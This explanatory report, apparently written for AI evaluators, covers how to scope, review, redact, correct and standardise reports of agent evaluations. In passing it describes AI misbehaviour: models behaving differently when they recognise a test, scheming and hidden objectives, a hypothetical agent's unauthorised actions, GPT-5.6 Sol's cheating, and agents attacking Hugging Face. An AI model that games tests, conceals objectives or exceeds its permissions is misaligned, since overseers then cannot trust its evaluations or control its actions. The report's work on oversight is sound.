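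An evaluator provably can't work out the ED, the difference in an agent's behavior between runs that look like a test and runs that don't, from an average score. For example, one agent might break a rule in every run that looks like a test and in no others, while another breaks it in half the runs of each kind. If half the runs look like a test, both agents score 50%, and adding more runs in the same proportion won't distinguish them.

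The effect on a claim depends on its form:

| Class | Typical claim | What the evaluator can still publish |
|---|---|---|
| ED-stable | "The agent can do this" | The claim, for the tested conditions |
| ED-degraded | "The agent does this in 8% of cases" | A direction or range for real use, without a single figure |
| ED-inverted | "The rate is below 10%", when the ED implies that it is higher in real use | The test result only |
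| ED-undetermined | Any claim for which nobody can estimate the ED | A weakened claim, with the evidence that would settle it |

In the researchers' example of an inverted claim, a model schemes in 5% of test runs and the limit is 10%. If other evidence suggests an ED of −20 points, the rate in real use would be 5 + 20 = 25%, well over the limit even though the model passed the test.

### Narrowing a claim with TRACE

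TRACE, short for Test-Recognition Audit for Claim Evaluation, is the researchers' procedure for getting from a broad claim to one that the evidence supports:

1. Quote the original claim and put it in measurable form, with the behaviour, the scoring rule, the intended use and whether a higher score is safer.
2. Construct versions of the tasks that resemble ordinary use. Ask people who don't know which version is which to tell them apart, and list the features that give the test away. If no defensible version is possible, the claim is ED-undetermined.
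3. Collect the available evidence of recognition, such as changes in behaviour, remarks in the transcripts and, if the developer gives access, signals inside the model.
4. Run the realistic versions on the same model version and estimate the ED. Remove the suspicious features one at a time to see which ones matter.
5. Classify the claim, narrow it, and print the original and narrowed versions side by side with the reason for the change.

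The minimum report gives both versions of the claim, the behaviour and its scoring rule, and which direction is safer. It describes how the auditor built the two sets of conditions, and lists the model version, access date, sampling settings, tools and excluded cases. It gives the ED with its uncertainty, or states that the ED could not be estimated. It also includes the kinds of evidence available, the effect of removing each feature, and the share of the original tasks that the auditor reran. For a claim about a limit, the auditor has to set the limit beforehand.

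Nobody has yet tested TRACE on a live evaluation. Vishwarupe and colleagues applied it to published accounts of earlier incidents and did not measure an ED in any of them. The closest evidence comes from the OpenAI and Apollo experiments, which show that reasoning about a test can change behaviour, but not how the models behave in ordinary use. It is also unknown whether two auditors would narrow the same claim in the same way.

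The procedure also has practical problems. Detecting the difference between 8% and 12% for Agent K would take about 880 independent runs under each set of conditions. A model may still identify the realistic version as a test from clues that people miss, in which case the measured ED could be too small. If the developer alone decides what counts as ordinary use, it can choose conditions that favour its product. Vishwarupe and colleagues therefore want outsiders to be able to challenge that choice.

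Without running the whole procedure, a small evaluator can still rerun some of the tasks in a more realistic form and report both rates, or state that it did not check.

### What the rules ask for

Laws and standards may call for claims that an evaluation can't support, even when the claims are narrowed. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, argue that rules increasingly assume there is evidence that a model has no hidden objectives, while evaluators mostly observe its outputs. A model that conceals an objective during every test produces the same test results as a model without one. Behavioural tests can show that a capability is present or set bounds on how biased a model is, but they can't establish that deception is absent.

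The researchers examined 21 governance instruments, including a few only for comparison, and discussed seven in detail. For each instrument, they compared the model access that its accepted evidence implicitly requires with the access that independent evaluators normally get, and they call the difference the audit gap. They call a safety claim fragile if no independent party can reproduce the check or if the evidence is the wrong kind to support the claim, but a fragile claim may still be true.

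Of the seven frameworks, the researchers judged California's SB-53 to have a gap that current arrangements can't close. Singapore's testing framework did best, because many of its claims are narrow enough to check with behavioural tests. The other five, including the EU AI Act, had gaps that wider access could in principle close. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, although they report that the overall result held when they changed the disputed ratings.

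Seth and Sankarapu's argument about concealment is strongest for a model that never reveals its hidden objectives. A model that hides them imperfectly may reveal them in a varied set of tests, so clean results are still some evidence that a model has none. They propose adding evidence from inside the model, and cite a study in which simple detectors caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses, with false alarms on 1% of honest ones. The detectors required access that outside evaluators rarely have. At those rates, if one response in 1,000 were deceptive, more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Seth and Sankarapu accept that such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap left by behavioral tests.

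*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that governments had converged on requiring tests but in most cases had not addressed what passing one would mean. An evaluator who writes "passed the required tests" should therefore name the tests and the pass mark.

AISI's study of whether Claude models would sabotage safety research is a good example of how to state a result's limits. AISI wrote that the results were not enough to conclude that the models would never sabotage such research in real conditions, because the models might have recognised the test and AISI had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

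### Which limits belong beside the headline

A limit should go beside the headline if knowing it would change the reader's decision, and the rest can go in the body of the report. If a report listed every limit in full, few people would read to the end, and those who did might conclude that the result was worthless.

Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists many limits of the Zero Energy test. The models had no misuse safeguards, no security team responded to the attack, one Windows protection was off, the software lacked recent patches, and the network was small and had no cloud services. For a company deciding how much to spend on its defences, the lack of a security team probably matters most, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre was right to raise it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive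 Capabilities*, the agency warned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team, but it still told organisations to act.

A regulator deciding whether to allow the product would care more about the safeguards. In response to the result, OpenAI pointed out that AISI had tested a pre-release version and that the product had stricter protections, as TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reported. If a report has both kinds of reader, it should state both limits near the headline, which takes two sentences.

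### When a result expires

The scope statement should also specify the event that ends the claim's validity, usually a new model version or a change to the settings, tools or safeguards. An event is better than a date alone, because a developer may replace a model the day after publication or leave it unchanged for a year. A date for repeating the test is still useful, because providers sometimes make changes without announcing them.

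A result can become outdated even if the system stays the same. The result of a safeguard test may no longer hold once someone publishes a new way around the safeguards. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated technique for breaking the best-defended systems, which earlier tests could not have covered. Companies' own assessments can become outdated in the same way. After the Zero Energy result, the NCSC advised treating cyber risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated, Engadget reported, although many of the networks in those analyses have presumably changed little.

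Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter it. AISI found that filtering a biological model's training data was an effective safeguard but might not remain so after further training. A claim about an open-weight model should cover only the unmodified weights.

### Agent K's scope statement

The event that ends the claim about Agent K has already happened, because the developer released a new build on 2 June. Before writing the statement, the evaluator has to look up two things missing from the summary of the records: the language of the tasks and whether the safeguards were on. Suppose the logs show that every task was in English and that the standard safeguards were on. The statement could then read:

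> These results apply to the 1 May build of Agent K at medium reasoning effort, with its standard safeguards on. They do not apply to the released build of 2 June, which runs at high effort. The evaluation covered only unauthorised actions, in 80 English-language tasks without internet access and 32 with it. Of the 160 runs with internet access, 60 reached the time limit and have no score. The evaluator did not check whether Agent K recognised the test or behaves differently in customers' work. These results no longer apply after any change to the model, effort setting, tools or safeguards.

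The sentences about the released build and the 60 unscored runs belong beside the headline, because either could change a buyer's decision.

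## Who reviews the draft, what may be withheld, and how are errors corrected?

Once the draft about Agent K has its scope statement, people who did not write it need to read it. Four kinds of reader catch different mistakes: a colleague who recalculates the numbers, an expert in the subject, someone who sees only the headline and summary, and the agent's developer. The first three should finish before the developer sees the draft, so that the developer comments on settled figures. But if the evaluator finds a flaw that could hurt people now, the evaluator needs to tell the developer immediately.

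### Three reviews before the developer's

The colleague who checks the numbers should get the run logs, the written definitions and the draft, but not the analyst's code, because rerunning the same code would repeat any mistake in it. Starting from the logs, the colleague would notice the 60 unscored runs that the draft about Agent K omits. The check has to cover every number in the title, summary, charts and press release, because these numbers often come from an earlier version of the analysis.

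Evaluators increasingly give this work to AI agents, whose work also needs checking. METR and Redwood researchers investigating the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. They acknowledged that AI agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an agent recalculates Agent K's rates, a person should still trace the main ones back to the logs.

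The subject expert checks whether the figures mean what the draft claims. For Agent K, this could be a security engineer who reads some of the tasks and the ten flagged transcripts. The engineer might notice that the agent had to open a "forbidden" folder to do its job. The expert should not have written the tasks, since someone who wrote an ambiguous instruction already knows what it was supposed to mean and may miss the ambiguity.

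The third reader spends two minutes with the title, summary and main chart, then writes down which system did what, how often and under which conditions. From the original draft, this reader would probably write that the version of Agent K on sale is safe and breaks a rule one time in 50, neither of which is in the records.

### What the developer can correct

A developer knows things an evaluator can't see, such as whether a server was running the wrong copy of the model. It also has a commercial interest in the result. The evaluator should therefore ask for comments in writing, with a reason for each and a deadline, and decide on each one separately. Agent K's developer might send these:

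| Request | Response |
|---|---|
| Correct the effort setting | Check the logs, and change it if they agree |
| Remove one flag, because the agent had permission for that action | Have a person read the transcript, and apply the same reading of the rules to every run |
| Remove a customer's name and a server address | Remove them and mark the omission |
| Remove the steps of an attack that still works | Remove the steps, but keep the finding and its rate |
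| Call the unauthorised actions "unexpected initiative" | Refuse, because readers would no longer know what happened |
| Leave out the 8% because the June build is better | Refuse, but print the developer's claim and state that nobody has tested it |

The second request needs the most care. If the developer is right about one flagged action, the same reading of the rules may also clear other flagged actions or make some unflagged ones violations. Correcting only the action the developer disputed would bias the violation rate downwards.

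It is reasonable to give a developer time to fix a dangerous flaw before the details become public. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes an OpenAI document on outside assessments whose principles would give AI companies time to fix findings before publication and let them request redactions.

But a delay can make a finding useless. Suppose the evaluator finishes the report on Agent K on 20 May, and the developer gets 30 days to respond. The report comes out on 19 June, 17 days after the new build replaced the one it describes. The developer can then dismiss it as outdated, and the first customers have bought the new build without knowing about the 8%. A shorter delay that applies only to the details of the flaw avoids most of these problems.

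### How redactions change a finding

A redacted report can mislead even if every remaining sentence is true. If Agent K's developer had the right to remove anything about an unannounced browser tool, it could remove all the runs with internet access, and readers would see only the 0.5% rate. Replacing the tool's name with "a browser tool" would protect the developer's secret and still let readers see the 8% rate for runs with internet access.

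Letting developers block whole reports distorts the public record in the same way. Suppose evaluators examine ten systems and find serious problems in three, and the developers block two of those three reports. The public then sees serious problems in one of eight reports, or 12.5%, when the true share is 30%.

Publication terms vary a lot. A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, asked companies which arrangements they had used with outside evaluators. The options included letting evaluators publish without approval after the model's release, letting them publish after a company review with possible redactions, promising in advance to print an independent report in full in the model card, and having the company review and publish the report itself.

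METR worked under stricter terms than most of these when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. It had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR still reported the model's frequent cheating, so the approval requirement didn't block every unfavourable finding, but readers can't tell whether the post would have been different without it. METR disclosed the requirement at the top of the post, which at least lets readers take it into account.

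### The METR and Redwood pilot

METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter limits on publication in return for deeper access when they reviewed OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. Their two researchers had escorts on site and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, The Straits Times reported, and OpenAI had the right to redact sensitive information from it.

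Unlike in some earlier evaluations, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose those redactions. Readers of the summary therefore cannot judge whether OpenAI removed anything important. OpenAI's fixes also remained unverified. The review covered the monitoring system only as it stood on or before 21 July, although OpenAI was already expanding the system.

The two groups acknowledged these limits, saying that the pilot was not meant to provide full public transparency about the monitoring system and that they expected more in future, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders with deep access can find flaws a company has missed, but readers can learn little from it about how safe the monitoring is now.

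### Later agreements with OpenAI

In November 2026, OpenAI announced assessments by the research organisations METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of the agreements give evaluators more freedom to describe what they had to leave out.

As part of a pilot, Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its right to explain publicly the conditions and limitations of its work as essential to the pilot. Under the terms quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but may not request redactions simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what employees say in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI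 declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out similar terms for a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment evaluations. Transluce has editorial control, but OpenAI sees the report first and can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce will publish what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected the conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted report.

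| Assessment | OpenAI's control over publication | What the evaluator can tell readers |
|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol | Must approve the post | That approval was a condition |
| METR and Redwood, monitoring | May redact the public summary | The general terms, but not the redactions on their own authority |
| Apollo Research | May request redactions of confidential information | How redactions and refusals affect the conclusions |
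| Transluce | May request redactions, and no results on internal-only models | Which access OpenAI declined, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction in Transluce's agreement. If the model that OpenAI uses only internally turns out to be the most deceptive, the public report can't include that result. The board committee will know, but its members can't warn the public on Transluce's behalf.

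Critics wanted much more access, because Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. Limited access affects the findings as well as the wording of the report, because employees can point out problems that an evaluator would not think to look for.

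OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such assessments, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff not on the approved list. Mother Jones also objects that OpenAI can approve or reject members of some teams. Screening for security risks and conflicts of interest is sensible, but a company could use the same power to exclude its toughest critics. An evaluator can reduce that risk by reporting how many people the company rejected and the reasons it gave.

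The AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, has a standard called AEF-1 for the terms of independent evaluations. According to NPR, it sets minimum operating conditions and includes questions about the conditions of the evaluation and conflicts of interest. An independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days, according to AEF-1. SecureBio's disclosure under the standard shows that it had four to test Astra. The standard is voluntary and could not get SecureBio more time, but the disclosure let readers see how far the test fell short. Transluce also plans to document its conditions under AEF-1. Its head of governance chairs the Forum, so Transluce will be reporting against a standard it has a role in.

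### Funding, access and personal ties

Evaluators should also disclose their relationship with the developer, as ISED recommends, so that readers can consider possible bias and decide whether they need another test. Both payment and free access can matter. According to NPR, METR disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of computing power give it a reason to stay on cordial terms with AI companies. It otherwise takes no payment from them. METR also disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI companies' staff, and that some people on the project had close personal relationships with employees of such companies.

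The field is small, and the people who understand these systems have often worked with the companies that build them, so some ties are hard to avoid. An evaluator can still keep someone with a close tie out of the scoring, or have someone without a close tie check the scores.

Business relationships outside the evaluation belong in the disclosure too. Accenture has a partnership to evaluate Anthropic from the inside, and it also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's tools to companies. NPR found that neither firm's press release addressed the possible conflict. Goodfire may be a less obvious case. thezvi relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If that is accurate, readers of Goodfire's findings should know about it. Critics have interests as well, and Mother Jones ends its article by disclosing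 that its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

In the case of FrontierMath, the disclosure came late. OpenAI had funded the benchmark, but its agreement with Epoch AI kept this secret until December 2024, when OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored 25.2% on the benchmark. Previous models had scored no more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know about the funding. OpenAI also had access to many of the problems and solutions, and had verbally agreed not to train on them.

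None of this proves that the o3 score was wrong, and Epoch AI's lead mathematician said he believed it was accurate. But he said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. If Epoch had disclosed the arrangement when it released the benchmark, readers could have treated the score with the same caution from the start.

A useful disclosure covers money, free access and computing power, other business with the developer or its competitors, personal ties, and anything the developer saw before the test. Listing these facts is more informative than writing "The evaluator has no conflicts of interest", because readers may disagree with the evaluator about what counts as a conflict.

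### What each audience should receive

Some material has to stay out of the public report whatever the developer wants. ISED distinguishes three audiences: the public, trusted bodies such as governments and oversight institutions, and the developers or owners of the system. It also names three kinds of material that may be unsafe to publish. In practice, its advice leads to different decisions for each audience:

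| Material | Public | Trusted bodies | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous content, such as questions about making weapons | How the evaluator built and checked the dataset, perhaps with harmless artificial examples | The content itself, after vetting and only if they need it | What it needs to fix the problem |
| Methods for getting around safeguards | A general description from which nobody could work out the method | The method, over a secure channel | The method, so that it can repair the safeguards |
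| Unpublished test items | A description and a few examples | The items, if the body runs or checks the test | As few as possible |

The developer should get the full details of an attack on its safeguards but see as little as possible of the reserved test items. If it trains a model on those items, or on artificial questions derived from them, later scores will be too high. ISED suggests reserving some items and comparing scores on them with scores on the published ones. If a model scores 80% on the published items and 60% on equally difficult reserved ones, it has probably learned from the published set. Researchers still debate how many items to reserve, but ISED argues that only a large share reduces the risk substantially.

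The public report on Agent K can give all the counts but describe the four tasks with flagged runs only in general terms. The developer can have the transcripts of those runs. If a transcript shows a working attack on a widely used product, the product's maker also needs to know, even though it had no part in the evaluation.

### Marking what is missing

Readers need to know when information has been withheld and whether it matters. METR uses a short redaction statement for this. The one in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined risks from agents used inside four AI companies, says that no redacted information was important to the conclusions except where noted. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a report on the Hugging Face attack, gives a similar assurance.

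A list of what was removed is better still. When a reader asked about METR's evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR replied that the redactions covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He wrote that none of them affected the conclusions or tone. Sato considers company review reasonable for a public post that doesn't claim to be formal oversight. His defence of the review is fair, but the list would have helped more readers if it had been in the report itself.

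The evaluator can put a note where the material used to be, with the kind of information, the reason, who asked for the removal and the effect on the conclusion:

> The evaluator removed the name of an internal tool and one server address at the developer's request, because they are confidential. The removal does not affect any count or conclusion.

If removing material affects the conclusion, the evaluator has to weaken the conclusion or explain that readers can't check it. If the agreement forbids even a note about the removal, the report should describe that term. If the agreement forbids describing the term too, the evaluator should think hard before signing it.

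### Two corrections from 2026

Published results can still be wrong after all these reviews. METR corrected its time horizons in March 2026, lowering the figures for recent models by up to 20%. A 20% cut reduces a five-hour horizon to four hours. If horizons double every four months, that moves a model back just under six weeks on the trend.

METR calculates a time horizon by fitting a curve to an agent's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. When an agent fails few of the available tasks, the result depends heavily on the assumptions behind the curve. Those assumptions contained a mistake that rerunning the same code would not have revealed. A colleague might have found it by writing a separate analysis from the logs or refitting the data under other reasonable assumptions. The correction is smaller than the usual margin of error for recent models, but it matters because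 it lowers their time horizons more than those of older models, which makes progress look slightly slower.

ARC Prize's launch results for ARC-AGI-3 also changed. The March 2026 version of its paper reported a top score of 0.37%, by Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. After rescoring, the April version ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50%. Every model still scored below 1% on games that people can solve, so the main conclusion held, but anyone who had reported that Google's model led needed to correct that.

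The scoring check might have caught this before launch. If the program applied the rule wrongly, scoring a few recorded games from each model by hand and comparing the results with the program's could have exposed the error. If the rule itself was the problem, recalculating the scores under another defensible rule would have shown that the order of the models was unstable. Either way, scores this close to zero were a weak basis for naming a leader.

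### What a correction notice contains

A correction should appear at the top of the report and wherever the evaluator published the wrong figure, including summaries, leaderboards and social media posts. It needs:

- The date, and the versions of the report it affects.
- The old and new figures side by side, with their uncertainty.
- The cause of the error, and how the evaluator looked for the same error elsewhere.
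- Every conclusion, ranking or chart that changes, and whether the main conclusion still holds.
- A link to the old version, so that people who cited it can see what it contained.

Epoch AI's first acknowledgement of OpenAI's funding, a footnote in the fifth update of the paper, fell short of this. It thanked OpenAI "for their support in creating the benchmark" but did not mention that OpenAI had seen many of the problems.

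If Agent K's developer repairs a fault after publication, the original result is still right for the build tested, so the evaluator should leave it unchanged. The evaluator can add a dated note about the repair and whether anyone has verified it. If an error in the report overturns its main conclusion, it is better to withdraw the report than to leave a wrong headline above a correction.

Suppose the evaluator publishes the 8% rate for Agent K on 20 June, and a reader then points out that two of the flagged actions were allowed. The notice could read:

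> Correction, 10 July. The version of 20 June reported unauthorised actions in 8 of 100 scored runs with internet access. The correct figure is 6 of 100, with a 95% interval of about 3% to 12% if the runs were independent. The reviewer had used an outdated list of the agent's permissions. The evaluator has checked all 500 scored runs against the correct list and found no other errors. The result without internet access is unchanged, and the rate with access is still higher. The earlier version remains available.

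## Do published reports follow the reporting standards?

The evaluator of Agent K has published guidance on what the report should contain. Since 2025, researchers and government bodies have published several standards for reporting AI evaluations. All are voluntary, and they differ in which tests they cover and whether anyone scores the reports.

### Five standards

The most detailed standard is *STREAM (ChemBio)*, for which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from governments, civil society, universities and AI companies. It sets out what developers should publish about benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups: the threat behind the test, how the test works and who scores it, elicitation, the model's results, the baseline for comparison, and the interpretation.

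An assessor decides whether a report satisfies each criterion fully, partially or not at all. To satisfy a criterion partially, a report must contain every element that STREAM's rubric lists as the minimum, so a report with two of three minimum elements scores the same as a report with none. To satisfy it fully, the report must also contain all or most of the elements listed for full credit. This level requires more judgment, because the assessor has to decide what counts as "most".

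If some details are too dangerous to publish, the developer can show them to an independent body, such as a government AI institute, and include a statement from that body in the report.

Audit cards describe the circumstances of an audit as well as its results. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lists six things to report: who the auditors are, what they evaluated, how they did it, what access and resources they had, how the developer chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Auditors should also give their justifications, assumptions and limitations for all six. An audit card can be part of an existing report.

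*Evaluation Cards* describes software that collects published results and shows readers what is missing from them. It traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, it traces GPT-5's reported score of 0.994 on MATH, a mathematics benchmark, to accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500, reported by Artificial Analysis. The software also shows whether others could repeat the test, how complete the documentation is, who reported the score, and whether it can be compared with other scores.

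The US standards institute, NIST, released a draft of AI 800-2 on 30 January 2026, with comments open until 31 March. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says the draft is mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. Its last three practices concern reporting. Practice 3.1 covers statistical analysis and uncertainty, which NIST treats in more depth in AI 800-3. Practice 3.2 covers sharing details and data, including individual results and, as an emerging practice, transcripts. Practice 3.3 covers qualified claims, which are claims presented with their limits. NIST does not appear to have published a final version, and other guidance was still citing the draft in July 2026.

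That guidance was the *Best Practice* of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, written for third-party evaluators who use existing automated tests. It doesn't cover evaluations of agents, tests of propensity and safeguards, or the interpretation of results. Agent K's evaluation is outside that scope both because it tests an agent and because it tests propensity, although many of the practices still apply to agents. *Best Practice* builds on the NIST draft, so where the two agree, their agreement isn't independent support. NIST (2026) also reports that the consensus at the Network's December 2025 meeting reflected much of the work of NIST's own centre.

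| Standard | Written for | Covers | How compliance is judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Developers, and outsiders who assess their reports | Chemical and biological benchmarks | Assessors score each criterion at one of three levels |
| Audit cards | Auditors | Any kind of evaluation, with its context | A checklist, with no official assessor |
| Evaluation Cards | Researchers, policymakers and other readers | Published results from many benchmarks | Software flags missing information, with no pass mark |
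| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Technical staff who evaluate AI systems | Automated benchmarks | No scoring |
| International Network | Third-party evaluators | Automated tests, mostly of capability | No scoring |

NIST is also drafting a document with firmer rules, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026). It uses "shall" for anything an organisation must do before it can claim that its documentation conforms. Adoption would still be voluntary, but a false claim of conformity would be easy to identify. The draft covers only datasets and models, and it defines a model as its architecture and parameters. NIST left whole systems for later because the practice of documenting them is less mature. Yet GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another, so evaluators of agents most need rules for documenting whole systems.

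### Which checks the standards include

Most of the checks in the earlier sections appear in at least one of the five standards, but no standard has all of them:

| Check | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Exact model version | STREAM and the Network, which adds the provider, code version and settings |
| Number of runs and uncertainty | STREAM, AI 800-2 and the Network |
| Automated judge compared with people | The Network recommends it, and under STREAM the report states whether anyone did it |
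| Safeguards on or off | STREAM, audit cards and the Network |
| Plan registered in advance | Evaluation Cards and the Network, and STREAM for what would overturn the conclusion |
| Signs that the system recognised the test | The Network and Evaluation Cards |
| Limits of the conclusion | Audit cards and AI 800-2 |
| How the developer chose and paid the evaluator | Audit cards |
| Event that ends the result's validity | Audit cards |
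| A way for readers to submit corrections | Audit cards |

The main requirements of all five standards omit four checks. The first is a table that tracks runs from planning to scoring and gives the reason for each exclusion, as CONSORT requires for patients in medical trials. The second is having a colleague recalculate the headline figures from the logs, although audit cards include a statement of whether anyone reviewed the work independently. The other two are printing the worst result next to an overall verdict and rerunning some tasks in a more realistic form.

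The recalculation would be useful even to people who write standards. *Evaluation Cards* reports 101,843 results and 10 interviews in its abstract, but 101,955 and 12 in its main text. These differences don't change the findings, but a colleague who compared the summary with the data would have noticed them.

The AI 800-2 draft treats the number of runs per task mainly as a choice between cost and certainty. In their comment on the draft, Princeton University researchers ask for repeated runs to be a basic requirement. They also want evaluators to record the agent's confidence in each answer, which the draft leaves out.

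### What the EU code requires

The EU's general-purpose AI code of practice is a voluntary code that developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an appendix to its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate three properties:

- Internal validity means that the result reflects what the test was supposed to measure. For Agent K, the flagged actions would have to be real violations and not mistakes by the judge.
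- External validity means that the result holds outside the test. The 8% rate with internet access would have to say something about customers' work.
- Reproducibility means that another team could repeat the evaluation and get a similar result.

External validity is the hardest of the three to demonstrate, because many evaluators have no evidence from real use or from realistic versions of the tasks.

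Staufer and colleagues also examined how 21 governance frameworks, including laws, voluntary norms and company policies, deal with audit reporting. Of six sets of national or regional regulations, only the EU's required or recommended all nine parts of an audit card. The researchers judged the EU's rules from the AI Act and a late draft of the code. Only eight of the 21 frameworks addressed reporting on how developers choose and pay auditors, and only two addressed reporting on the auditors' access and resources.

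### Three model reports compared with STREAM

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, compared the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro with STREAM. They chose these reports for being among the most detailed public ones of spring 2025. For most evaluations, two researchers independently scored every criterion. All three then settled disagreements, by majority vote if necessary, and asked the companies for comments.

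Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, so at most 23 apply to a single evaluation. The paper gives these counts:

| Report | Evaluation | Criteria at least partially satisfied |
|---|---|---:|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, on laboratory protocols | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| o3 | Long-form questions on biological risk | 8 of 22 (36%) |
| Claude Opus 4 | Part of LAB-Bench, on biology research (the report's highest count) | 11 of 23 (48%) |
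| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Two evaluations that share the report's highest count | 5 of 19 (26%) |

The companies could improve a lot by copying each other. For example, Google gave confidence intervals for a virology test but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were satisfied at least partially by one or more reports, and eight of those were satisfied fully by at least one.

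None of the reports satisfied the other seven criteria. The most notable omissions were an example question, full details of the elicitation, and the results that would have led the developer to a different conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but didn't state how the benchmarks would combine to change its overall judgement. Without such a statement, readers can't tell whether any result would have made the developer consider its model dangerous.

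Omissions affect what readers conclude. For example, Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other sources, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and may have matched them on the rest. Their comparison makes the model look better than it should on the virology test, because the experts took a harder version in which they had to find every correct answer.

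OpenAI used the easier version of the same virology test for o3, with one correct answer per question. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, which suggested no progress. SecureBio, which had developed the test, later gave both models the harder version, and o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Scores on the easier version may have reached their ceiling. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommended method, which was published only after OpenAI's report. But a warning about the easier format would have helped readers interpret the tie.

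All three reports came out before STREAM, so the comparison doesn't show that the companies ignored it. The three researchers also helped write STREAM, so they assessed the reports against their own view of what matters. Because they chose unusually detailed reports, the typical report of the time was probably worse. Some companies had published no report for their best models, or too little to compare.

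### What twenty reports say about the auditors

The reports that Staufer and colleagues examined date from October 2023 to February 2025 and came from both developers and outside evaluators. They scored each report from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive) on the nine parts of an audit card:

| Part | Average score |
|---|---:|
| Limitations | 1.30 |
| What was evaluated | 1.25 |
| How it was evaluated | 1.15 |
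| Justifications | 1.10 |
| Review and communication | 1.10 |
| Who the auditors were | 0.75 |
| Assumptions | 0.56 |
| Access and resources | 0.35 |
| How the developer chose and paid the auditors | 0.15 |

The reports described the tests much better than they described the people who ran them. Only three of the 20 gave any information about selection, payment or conflicts of interest, and they mostly described the people hired to provide human baselines. None of the 20 reports named an event after which its result would no longer apply.

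Reports from the same organisation also varied. Google DeepMind's four documents had average scores ranging from 0.56 to 1.44, so its staff evidently knew how to write fuller reports than some of those they published.

The first ten reports in this period have an average audit card score of 0.87 and the last ten 0.86, so the scores don't support Reed and colleagues' impression that reports have become more detailed over time. The comparison is weak, though, because the two groups come from different mixes of organisations.

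### The gaps across 101,843 results

*Evaluation Cards* covers far more results in much less depth. Its software examined 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, with results from 30 organisations. It checked whether each result came with the few settings needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature and the maximum output length. At least one setting was missing for 96.5% of the results. For agent results, the software also checked for the evaluation's plan and limits, and found neither in any of them.

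Gringras and Salahshoor's survey found a similar gap in academic papers. In the *Evaluation Cards* data, developers seem to report fewer of the basic settings than outside evaluators do. For 180 model-benchmark pairs that both groups had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings and the outside evaluators' entries contained 16.6% of them.

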